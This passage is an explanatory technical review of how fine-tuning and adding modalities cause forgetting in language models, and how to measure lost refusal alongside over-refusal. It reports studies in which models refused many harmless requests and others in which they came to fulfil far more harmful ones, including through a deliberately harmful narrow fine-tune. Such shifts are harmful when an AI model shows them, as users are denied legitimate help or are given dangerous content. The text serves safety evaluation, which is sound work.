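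PathWeave's forgetting rates also mix accuracies with caption scores, which measure how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost 90.4 points on captions for depth maps and an average of 40.7 points on questions about sounds. Both losses are close to 90% of what the model had scored after learning the task, although the first is more than twice as large in points.

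Another comparison is misleading because of a mistake in the paper's table, which lists 149.9 for ordinary fine-tuning on 3D shapes and 73.5 for PathWeave. The first figure is the sum of a caption score (108.2) and an accuracy (41.7), while the second is an average. The average for ordinary fine-tuning is 75.0, so PathWeave learned the new modality almost as well.

### Comparing with a model trained on one modality

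Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of mixed units by training a separate "expert" model for each modality and dividing each result by the expert's result on the same test. Their backward relative gain averages these ratios over the earlier modalities. A score of 100% means the model matches the experts on average.

After training on a new modality, they average the language model's new weights with its earlier ones, giving the new ones less weight as the sequence gets longer. They then freeze the language model and retrain all the projectors on 10% of the data from every modality so far. They tested this method on images, video, audio and 3D shapes, in that order and in reverse. After all four modalities, it reached 99.84%, which they call nearly lossless.

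The individual results are less even. The 99.84% is the average of about 102% in the original order and 98% in reverse. In the reverse order, the scores for each earlier modality, calculated from the paper's raw results, were:

| Modality, in order of training | Final score relative to expert |
|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 78% |
| Audio | 100% |
| Video | 115% |

The model's accuracy on questions about 3D shapes fell from 56.8% to 42.5%, but its high score on video made up for most of this loss in the average.

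The video score was high partly because the expert was weak. The expert answered 46.0% of the video questions correctly, while a model trained first on images and then on video, without any protection against forgetting, answered 55.5%. The earlier image training probably helped. A ratio above 100% can come from skills that carry over between modalities, and doesn't show that the model kept everything it learned. In the original order, the model finished at 112% of the video expert's score but had lost about 5% of its own earlier video score.

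All results come from single runs. The training changes the language model, but the tests include no text-only tasks, so the 99.84% figure does not measure how well the model handles typed prompts.

### Why a frozen encoder does not fix the answers

A model's answer to a sound depends on three parts:

answer = backbone(projector(encoder(sound)), prompt)

Freezing the encoder guarantees that the same recording produces the same sound features. If the projector is frozen too, the backbone receives the same vectors as before. But if further training changes the backbone, it can respond to those vectors differently. To guarantee the same answer, the developer has to freeze every part that processes the recording and the prompt, and keep the same generation settings.

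Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 3D shapes and then on audio, without any protection against forgetting. The shape encoder and projector stayed frozen, so the backbone still received the same information about the shapes, but it became much worse at turning that information into captions. The captioning score fell from 99.9 to 2.7, then rose to 37.3 after training on video, even though that stage contained no 3D shapes.

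They attribute part of the loss to a mismatch between the backbone and the old projectors, which they call misalignment. To correct it, they retrained only the projectors on a sample of old and current data. This raised the unprotected model's average score across the stages from 60% to 88% of the experts' level in the original order, and from 49% to 72% in the reverse order. These gains may overstate the role of misalignment, because the sample included examples of the old tasks and could also have taught the projectors to compensate for abilities the backbone had lost.

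Xu and colleagues dropped a stage from their earlier recipe in which they trained the encoder and projector together while the language model was frozen. They argue that an encoder trained this way may learn to make up for the language model's limitations and become worse at perception.

### Claims that an omni model loses nothing

Xu and colleagues claim that Qwen3-Omni matches single-modality models of the same size "without any degradation". To test this, they trained three base models, which had not yet had instruction training. One learned text, one also learned images and video, and one learned these together with sound. They matched the data for each shared modality and the amount of training. A selection of the results follows:

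| Test | Single-modality model | Omni model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| Programming in several languages (MultiPL-E) | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| University-level questions with images (MMMU) | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Questions about real-world photographs (RealWorldQA) | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| Video understanding (MVBench) | 71.9 | 69.5 |

The omni model scored higher on 7 of the 13 text tests and lower on 5, with an average gain of 0.7 points. It scored higher on 9 of the 12 image and video tests and lower on 3. These results support the claim for average performance on text and vision, but not for every test. The scores have no error bars, so some of the gains and losses may be noise.

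The comparison is also between models trained on different mixtures, not one model before and after an update, so it doesn't measure forgetting in the usual sense. Xu and colleagues credit the result to mixing modalities early in training, so it doesn't show that a developer can add sound to a finished text model without loss. They also didn't train a matching audio-only model, so they didn't test the claim for sound under equally controlled conditions.

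The finished omni models compared less favourably with their text-only counterparts. The instruction-trained model scored lower on 10 of 11 text tests and averaged 3.5 points lower across all 11. On logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), it scored 76.0 compared with 90.0. The version that reasons before answering scored lower on 11 of 12 tests. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the omni models as on par with the text-only ones. Differences in later training could explain some of the gap, because the researchers matched only the base models.

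The difference between the omni and text-only models is smaller in the next generation. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares its larger omni model with a text-only model and again calls them on par. The omni model scored lower on 10 of 12 tests of knowledge, instruction following, long documents, science and reasoning, usually by less than 3 points. The largest drop was from 62.0 to 57.0 on a long-document test.

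The controlled comparison for Qwen3-Omni didn't include safety, and it couldn't have shown much about refusal because it used base models, which have not yet learned to refuse. On the harmful-request part of VoiceBench, where a higher score means more refusals, the finished models scored 99.3 (ordinary version) and 97.2 (reasoning version). But Xu and colleagues compare these scores only with those of other audio models. They don't give results for the same requests typed to the text-only model, so a reader can't tell whether adding audio made refusal less reliable.

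The overall VoiceBench score would also give little warning that a model refuses fewer harmful requests, because it averages nine parts, only one of which contains such requests. A model could fulfill 9 more of every 100 harmful requests and lose just 1 point overall.

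## Testing general abilities and safety behaviour after each update

To learn what a training sequence did to abilities outside it, the developer adds columns to the results table, as with captioning in the three-task example, and compares their scores with the starting model's after every stage. For a group of M added tests, the average change after stage t is

(1/M) · Σ (R(t,i) − R(0,i)), for i = 1 to M

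where R(0,i) is the starting model's score on test i. Safety behaviour needs at least two columns of its own, because a model can get worse by refusing too little or by refusing too much.

### TRACE: separate scores for ability, instructions and safety

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this formula to define separate measures of change in text models' general ability, instruction following and safety. They trained five chat models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on eight tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks included school science questions, summaries of city council meetings, simplified German news, code completion and two sets of arithmetic problems. Researchers still use this task sequence, for example in *SAE-FD* (2026).

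The results looked very different with the added columns. The table shows the results with replay, which mixed 10% of the earlier data and some general instruction examples into the training data. School mathematics (GSM8K) is one of six tests of general ability, none of which were in the sequence of fine-tuning tasks.

| Model | Backward transfer on the eight tasks | School mathematics | Average change on six general tests |
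|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | +2.6 | 26.1 → 3.0 | −2.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | +0.4 | 43.1 → 3.0 | −9.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | +0.2 | 23.7 → 4.8 | −2.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | +0.6 | 36.1 → 3.1 | −5.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | +1.1 | 33.2 → 8.2 | −2.9 |

(The paper's abstract gives 28.8 as the starting mathematics score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which doesn't match its table of results.)

All five models lost most of their ability to solve school mathematics problems, but backward transfer showed no forgetting in any of them. The average over the general tests also understates the loss. The smaller LLaMA model's mathematics score fell by 23 points, but its average change was only −2.3, largely because its scores rose by 8 points on questions in other languages and by 5 on reading comprehension.

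Some of the loss in mathematics may occur because the model learns to answer without writing out its reasoning. The answers in the two arithmetic tasks are just numbers. When Wang and colleagues tested reasoning after each stage, the score rose after the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. With written explanations added to the training data, the mathematics score was 12.7 points higher than after ordinary sequential training.

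The paper also states that training all the weights damages general ability more than LoRA does, but its results support this for only three of the five models. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was an exception, with an average change of −7.0 with LoRA and −2.6 with full training.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the trained LLaMA models' answers with those of their starting models. On 475 prompts testing instruction following, performance declined markedly with every training method. On 178 requests for hateful content, GPT-4 rated most pairs of answers as ties, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training on general tasks left safety largely unaffected.

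The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The requests cover only one kind of harm. A tie also doesn't show how many requests either model fulfilled, because two refusals tie and two equally harmful answers could too. The test included no harmless requests, so it couldn't detect whether a model had started refusing too much.

### CapTrack: a wider list of abilities

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, count as forgetting any systematic change that makes a model less capable, less reliable or worse to use. They assembled 28 existing benchmarks, some of them modified, and sorted what these measure into three groups:

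| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge and skills; reasoning; use of information in the prompt; keeping to the evidence; robustness to rewording, new subjects and other languages |
| WILL: what it does by default | Willingness to answer; how much of the relevant information it gives; style and length |
| HOW: how it carries out instructions | Following instructions; output format; use of tools; keeping to earlier instructions in a conversation; handling long documents; citing sources |

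They tested seven text models: Qwen3 with 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. (Gemma 3 also accepts images, but they used only text.) All seven had already had instruction training. They trained each model further on legal or medical data mixed with general data, for a single pass, and compared instruction training on 60,000 examples with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 126,000 pairs of answers. DPO raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as its reference.

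Each result is a relative change from the starting model's score, a measure that Thede and colleagues acknowledge favours models with high starting scores. They call a loss of 1–5% minor, 5–10% moderate, 10–20% major and anything above 20% catastrophic. These are some of the changes after instruction training on the legal data, averaged within each model family:

| Capability | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
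|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the relevant information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma but stayed stable in Qwen. Among the CAN capabilities, the largest loss was Llama's 29.4% drop in other languages. The ability to follow earlier instructions in a conversation fell by 16.6% in Llama and 10.2% in Gemma. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

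Standard benchmarks missed much of this decline. After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but 16.4% lower on robustness to other languages.

Some changes in the table are not damage. A law firm, for example, may prefer shorter answers without emojis. The researchers leave the user to judge which changes are harmful.

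DPO caused much less forgetting than instruction training, with average losses of about 2.7% and 12.7% respectively in a comparison that matched the amount of data and the training settings. A developer should check whether the DPO models forgot less because they learned less, but they apparently learned at least as much about legal tasks. Averaged over the seven models, scores on a set of these tasks rose by 4.3% with DPO and 2.3% with instruction training in the main experiments. A smaller trial of reinforcement learning on three models gave an average loss of about 4%.

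The results on refusal are harder to interpret. On 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, DPO on legal data lowered the tendency to refuse by 1.1% in Qwen and 7.1% in Llama. As in the results of Bach and colleagues, a small relative fall in refusals can mean a large relative rise in harmful requests fulfilled. Training on general data instead of legal data weakened refusal further, so the legal subject matter was not the cause.

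The same suite also tests prompts with the final question removed. After instruction training, the tendency to attempt a response to these prompts fell by 17.5% in Llama and 54.9% in Gemma, as the models refused more often. This is weak evidence of over-refusal, because declining to guess at a missing question can be sensible. To test whether models still answer ordinary harmless requests, CapTrack uses school mathematics problems. These look nothing like harmful requests, so a model could start refusing everything that sounds slightly dangerous and still pass.

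### Two rates for safety behaviour

After stage t, the harmful-compliance rate is

H(t) = harmful requests fulfilled / harmful requests tested

and the over-refusal rate is

O(t) = harmless requests refused / harmless requests tested

The changes caused by training are H(t) − H(0) and O(t) − O(0), where 0 denotes the starting model. Lower is better for both rates, so a positive change means the model got worse.

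A model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of 0% and is useless. A model that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of 0% and no safety behaviour at all. Here is the three-task example again, with invented rates for the two new columns:

| | Harmful-compliance rate | Over-refusal rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| After stage 1 | 9% | 5% | 14% |
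| After stage 2 | 3% | 31% | 34% |
| After stage 3 | 18% | 2% | 20% |

The forgetting measure for the three tasks is 2.5 points regardless of the values in these columns. After stage 2, the model fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests but began refusing nearly a third of harmless ones, so a developer who looked only at harmful compliance would think it had become slightly safer. The final model has the lowest over-refusal rate of the four and would look the best on that measure alone, although it fulfils more than four times as many harmful requests as the starting model.

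Adding the share of harmful requests a model fulfils to the share of harmless requests it refuses helps to separate changes in its ability to tell them apart from changes in its overall caution. A model that refuses 30% of all requests at random fulfils 70% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones, so the sum is 100%. Any other rate of random refusal gives the same sum. A sum near 100% therefore means that the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a rising sum means that it is getting worse at doing so. If one rate falls by as much as the other rises, the model may only have become more or less cautious overall.

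The sum can't replace the two rates, because adding them gives equal weight to refusing a harmless question and fulfilling a harmful one. Few developers would consider these errors equally bad, and the right weighting depends on who will use the model and for what.

If training has left a model producing gibberish, it neither refuses harmful requests nor fulfils them, so its harmful-compliance rate falls. A report should give the share of gibberish answers separately. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should measure capability alongside safety, and that studies of fine-tuning often neglect to do so.

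### The test, step by step

A developer can obtain the two rates as follows:

1. Fix the prompt template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply), the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation), the maximum length of an answer and the sampling settings.
2. Choose several sets of harmful requests, and a set of harmless look-alikes to go with them. Keep all of them out of the training data.
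3. Test the starting model on everything before any training, and run the test more than once if the model samples its answers.
4. Repeat the same test after every stage, and save every answer.
5. Label each answer as fulfilling the request, refusing it or neither. If a judge model does the labelling, have people label a sample of the same answers.
6. Report both rates for each set of requests, with the number of requests, the starting model's rates and error bars.

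The prompt template needs particular care, because developers often adopt a new one for fine-tuning. If they test the starting model with the old template and the updated model with the new one, they can't tell how much of the change in scores came from training.

Harmless look-alikes are requests that resemble harmful ones but deserve an answer, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?" *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) builds look-alikes for models that take images by adding information to the prompt. For example, a request to pick out the researcher in a photograph of two people could lead the model to judge by appearance, but it becomes harmless when the prompt states that the person on the left leads a research project and the person on the right works in administration.

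Testing after every stage shows which update caused a problem, and in the example it is the only way to catch the over-refusal after stage 2.

Several sets of harmful requests are necessary because a single set, such as one limited to hate speech, may leave out the kind of harm that changed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark and judge. Results can differ just as much between sets of harmless requests. When Shayegani and colleagues gave a vision-language model extra safety training, its over-refusal rate stayed below 4% on their own harmless requests, which resembled the harmless examples used in training, but rose from 15.3% to 24.7% on MOSSBench, an outside set.

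### Errors made by the judge model

A test with hundreds of requests after every stage produces more answers than people can comfortably read, so researchers usually leave the labelling to a judge model. Its mistakes affect the measured rate in a predictable way. Suppose it recognises a share s of the answers that really fulfil a harmful request, and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. The measured rate is then

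measured H = s · H + f · (1 − H)

Take a judge with s = 90% and f = 5%. If the true rate is 2%, the judge reports 6.7%, and most of the answers it flags are false alarms. If the true rate rises to 10%, it reports 13.5%. The measured levels are too high, and the measured rise of 6.8 points is a little smaller than the true rise of 8. A developer who has estimated s and f from human labels can correct for this:

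H = (measured H − f)/(s − f)

The correction and any comparison between models are valid only if the judge's error rates stay the same after training. They may change, because training changes the style of the answers. For example, if an updated model refuses as often as the starting model but in vaguer words, the share of safe answers that the judge wrongly flags could rise from 5% to 10%. The measured rate would then rise from 6.7% to 11.6% with no change in behaviour. People should therefore check answers from both models.

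Researchers often describe the match between judge and human labels with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The judge supplied with SORRY-Bench, a widely used set of harmful requests, had a kappa of 81% when its developers compared it with human labels. If half the answers fulfil the request, chance agreement is 50%, and this kappa means that the judge and the human labels match on about 90% of answers. Kappa doesn't distinguish missed harmful answers from false alarms, so a report should also give s and f.

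Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models can make the same mistakes. Thede and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as their judge after comparing ten models. Replacing it with other judges typically moved the measured changes by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers read some of the answers themselves while writing the judge's instructions, but they report no systematic comparison with human labels.

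The label "fulfilled" also covers answers that differ greatly in how harmful they are. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two models for insults to use against a relative. One produced a list of abuse and the other a harmless remark about the economy, but the judge marked both as having fulfilled the request. The researchers suggest rating how harmful each answer is, as well as recording whether the model refused.

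### How much the measured rate varies

Fraser and colleagues wanted to compare ways of protecting safety during fine-tuning, but first checked whether they could measure safety reliably. They fine-tuned two small text models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers (Dolly and Alpaca), after removing anything related to safety. They ran each combination with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including those from a further experiment described below, they had 150 versions. They gave each version 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 categories.

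The harmful-compliance rate rose substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on details that most papers don't report. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 out of 440 requests with the same data and settings. A researcher who compared two protective methods using one seed each could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of the method.

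Part of the spread comes from sampling. The researchers ran the test five times on a single model at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness in the choice of each word. Results varied between runs, generally more for the fine-tuned models than for the starting models. One fine-tuned model answered the same hostile request about foreign students once with a reprimand and once with a string of xenophobic remarks.

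Temperature also mattered for Llama, whose versions fulfilled more harmful requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word. There was no clear difference for Mistral. Llama's ranges at the two temperatures overlapped, so a researcher with only one trained version might have concluded the opposite.

Fraser and colleagues recommend testing safety at all the settings that users can choose. Testing only at a temperature of 0 can miss harmful answers that users would see. The developer can still fix the settings in advance, and should compare the starting and updated models at identical settings, then repeat the whole comparison at others.

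In a further experiment, the researchers kept the instructions but replaced the human-written answers with ones that Llama itself had generated. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage, and one pass through the Dolly version slightly lowered the harmful-compliance rate. This suggests that the damage came mainly from the new content of the answers rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

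By contrast, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer harmful requests after training on the same kinds of data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after training. Results from such a service therefore can't show what fine-tuning alone does to a model.

The numbers may not apply to larger models. The paper describes both open models as instruction-tuned, but it links to versions without "Instruct" in their names, so the models tested may have had little refusal training to lose. That would affect how much the rates rose, but it wouldn't explain the spread between seeds.

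### The form of the request

All the requests in these tests were typed, and the models replied in words. A vision-language model can also reply with a point or a box marking a location in an image, which is called grounding. Robots use grounding to decide where to move, and programs that operate a computer screen use it to decide where to click.

Shayegani and colleagues tested whether refusal carries over to this kind of output. They built 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair use the same image and the same harmful question, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a point or box. A model that marked a target fitting the harmful purpose counted as complying. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused by the models as released, before any further training:

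| Requests | Five models, in words | Five models, grounding | Qwen3-VL-8B, in words | Qwen3-VL-8B, grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm (VLSU) | 62.9% | 19.4% | 78.0% | 9.7% |
| Social bias (BBQ-V) | 75.9% | 16.7% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Dangerous situations with robots (Asimov-2.0) | 43.8% | 12.7% | 45.7% | 4.9% |

Every model refused less often in grounding form on every set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap on direct harm, refusing 93.6% of requests in words and 74.1% in grounding form. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the bias requests, that reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but the model still marked a target in over 99%.

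The image and the question are the same in both forms, so the difference comes from the kind of output requested. The scoring may understate the difference, because marking a clearly irrelevant object counted as a refusal, and some of those answers could be failed attempts to comply. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, was the only judge that labelled the answers.

The gap determines what a test for forgetting can detect. If an update weakened Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal only in grounding, a developer who tested it only with questions answered in words would record no change. The gap is not itself forgetting, since these models had no further training in the experiment.

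Something close to this happened when the researchers added safety training. They varied the form of the safety examples and measured refusal on the direct-harm requests, together with over-refusal on MOSSBench:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Harmful requests refused, in words | Harmful requests refused, grounding | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Safety examples answered in words | 86.5% | 1.8% | 27.3% |
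| Safety examples in grounding form | 95.6% | 94.2% | 55.0% |
| Both forms | 92.9% | 96.5% | 24.7% |

When the safety examples were only in words, the score on the usual test improved by 8.5 points, but the model almost stopped refusing requests in grounding form. When the examples were only in grounding form, the model refused nearly all harmful requests in both forms, but also more than half of the harmless ones. The score for locating ordinary objects stayed about the same or rose slightly in all three cases, so the developer could not have detected either problem from it.

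A safety instruction in the system prompt had similar side effects. Shayegani and colleagues told the model that it could refuse by returning dummy coordinates. Refusals of direct-harm grounding requests rose from 9.7% to 39.5%, but refusals of matching harmless questions that called for answers in words also rose, from zero to 43.7%.

Safety scores can depend on the form of the input as well as the form of the output. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. They then gave it ordinary requests unrelated to that subject, 150 in text alone and 250 with an image. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for harmful or otherwise misaligned content, and they kept the worst of three answers to each request. The average score was 41.2 on the text requests and 70.7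 on those with images, compared with 1.4 on requests with images before fine-tuning.

The contrast was sharper when they trained fewer weights. With a LoRA rank of 8 in place of 128, the model scored 1.2 on text, close to the starting level, and 39.1 with images. A text-only test would have found almost nothing wrong. (The paper gives the same score, 39.12, for a different experiment in which only a tenth of the data was harmful, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

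This experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary updates than it appears from the scores, because the training data were deliberately harmful. Every training example also included an image, which could explain why the effect was stronger with images. The two sets of test requests weren't matched in content, so Gulati and Raval can't attribute the whole gap to the image. Their score measures how bad the answers to harmless requests are, so it can't be compared with the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests.

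When a developer adds sound to a model that handled only text and images, there is no starting score, H(0), for spoken requests because the starting model can't process speech. The best available reference is the starting model's response to the same requests in typed form. If it refused 98% of them, and the updated model refuses 98% when they are typed but only 85% when they are spoken, then refusal hasn't fully carried over to speech, even though the model hasn't forgotten how to refuse typed requests. Testing only typed requests would miss this gap.

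## Cases in which tasks were kept and refusal was lost

A model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its new training data contain nothing harmful. The first evidence came in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models for a single pass on ordinary instruction data and had GPT-4 judge the models' answers to harmful requests. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate before and after:

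| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training.

In the last row, an early multimodal case, researchers connected Llama to an image encoder and trained it to follow instructions about pictures. The model gave harmful answers to none of the test requests before this training and to almost a fifth of them afterwards.

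The Llama runs used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size, so careless training doesn't explain these results. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the loss of refusal worse. More passes through the data did not always worsen it, possibly because an overfitted model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected.

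OpenAI's service fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fraser and colleagues later found the opposite with GPT-4o-mini on the same kinds of data, so the 2023 figures may not describe what the service does now.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) attributes this loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting. Even if this is right, an ordinary forgetting score can reveal the loss only if performance on earlier tasks declines along with refusal. Qi and colleagues could not test whether the two decline together, because they trained each model for a single round.

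### Three text tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured both task forgetting and loss of refusal in the same models. They trained the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three TRACE tasks: code completion, summaries of German news and science questions. They used LoRA with 5,000 examples per task and ran the tasks in all six orders. After each stage, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

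The models kept the tasks well without any protection against forgetting. The forgetting measure, averaged over the orders, was at most 2.3 points. Poor learning doesn't explain the low figure, because the average final score on code rose from 9.8 to 54.1 in Mistral and from 7.3 to 52.8 in Llama. (The score measures how closely the model's code matches the reference.)

Yet harmful compliance ended above its starting level in every order:

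| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Average of the six orders | 68.7% | 33.5% |

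On average, Llama went from fulfilling 14 of the 240 requests to fulfilling about 80. A developer who reported only the 2.3 points of forgetting would have described task performance correctly but missed this change.

Mistral is a less clear case of lost refusal because it already fulfilled half of the harmful requests before this training. Its smallest rise, 5.8 points, could also be due to chance. An interval calculated from the two totals runs from about −3 to +15 points, although a paired analysis of the same requests would probably narrow it. The other rises are too large to be easily explained by the choice of test requests. Results also varied little between training runs, as three seeds of the first order gave final rates of 75.3% ± 1.3 for Mistral and 41.0% ± 2.5 for Llama.

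The harmful-compliance rate depended heavily on the order of the tasks. Llama's rate rose to only 10.4% after the science questions when it learned them first, but its final rate averaged 47.7% when it learned them last. The rate could also fall partway through a sequence. In the order that ended best for Mistral, it reached 72.9% after the summaries and then dropped to 57.9% after the code. A safety test on a single task, or in a single order, could therefore give a poor estimate of the rate after a different sequence.

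Refusal was lost even when the training tasks were not varied. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split one set of 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained models on each part in turn. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

### Similar task scores with very different safety behaviour

To see what would prevent the loss, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 training examples for each task. The safety examples included 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests paired with helpful answers. They chose requests that the starting model had already handled correctly.

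The model could learn from these examples in two ways. Replay trained it to produce the supplied answers. Distillation trained it to match the starting model's raw scores for each possible next token, called logits, on the same examples. The full training loss was

L = task loss + β · replay loss + α · distillation loss

Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives a 2×2 design: neither method, replay alone, distillation alone, or both. Because the safety examples are the same throughout, the design separates the effect of training on supplied answers from the effect of staying close to the starting model.

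The table gives the final rates, averaged over three of the six orders. The over-refusal rates come from 500 difficult harmless requests in OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Neither method | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
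| Both methods | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |

Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions. Average forgetting was at most 1.2 points with the protective methods and 2.3 without them. Someone who saw only the task results could not tell a model that fulfilled 70% of harmful requests from one that fulfilled 1%, or one that refused 4% of the difficult harmless requests from one that refused 66%.

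Distillation and replay had different effects because they have different training targets. Distillation kept each model close to its starting behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still fulfilled almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Replay reduced Mistral's compliance with harmful requests far below the starting level, but made it refuse many more harmless ones.

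Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench was so high before training that it could not rise much. The increase in over-refusal with replay is clearer on XSTest, another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama refused 4.8% of these before training, 24.9% after training with replay and 4.5% after training with distillation.

The 2×2 design also shows whether the effects add up. On Mistral, replay alone lowered harmful compliance by 68.6 points compared with training without protection, and distillation alone lowered it by 22.9. Added together, these would give an impossible rate of −21.9%. The actual rate with both was 7.1%, a difference of

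(7.1 − 46.7) − (1.0 − 69.6) = +29.0 points

At least 21.9 of those points arise because a rate can't fall below zero. The rest means that distillation undid some of replay's reduction in harmful compliance but also slightly reduced over-refusal.

The mix of safety examples also mattered. In two orders on Mistral, the researchers replaced the 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests with 250 of each, while using both methods. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by 11 to 15 points, and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

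The unprotected models trained for slightly fewer steps per task than the protected models (936 compared with 1,032), and their batches were arranged differently. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore ran a control with the same steps and batches as the protected models and both safety losses switched off. Harmful compliance was 71.2% in Mistral and 41.7% in Llama, close to the results of the original unprotected training, so the steps and batches explain very little of the difference between protected and unprotected models.

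### A general shift towards answering

Unprotected training reduced refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Llama's over-refusal rate on OR-Bench fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, which many users would welcome. The models may have become more willing to answer in general because the three tasks contain no refusals.

The sum of harmful compliance and over-refusal helps to test this reading, although the result depends on the choice of harmless requests:

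| Sum of the two rates | Llama, before → after | Mistral, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and OR-Bench | 78 → 49 | 65 → 74 |
| HarmBench and XSTest | 11 → 42 | 57 → 72 |

Llama seems to have become better at separating harmful from harmless requests when measured with OR-Bench, but much worse when measured with XSTest. Both results are compatible with a general shift towards answering. Llama had mistakenly refused many OR-Bench requests, so the shift helped it there. It had refused few of the harmless XSTest requests to begin with, so the shift brought almost no benefit to offset the rise in harmful compliance.

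Even if the loss were part of a general shift, it would be no less serious for a developer who needs the model to refuse. These rates also cannot show whether the model still recognises the harmful requests it answers, which takes a different kind of experiment.

The shift was much smaller in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama. Without protection, Gemma's harmful-compliance rate rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the six orders, with a range of 5.8% to 15.4%. The average is four times the starting rate, but the increase amounts to about 15 more requests out of 240. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report over-refusal for only one order. In that order, Gemma's over-refusal rate fell from 79.0% to 60.6% on OR-Bench but rose slightly on XSTest, from 16.0% to 18.0%, so the model did not become more willing to answer every kind of request.

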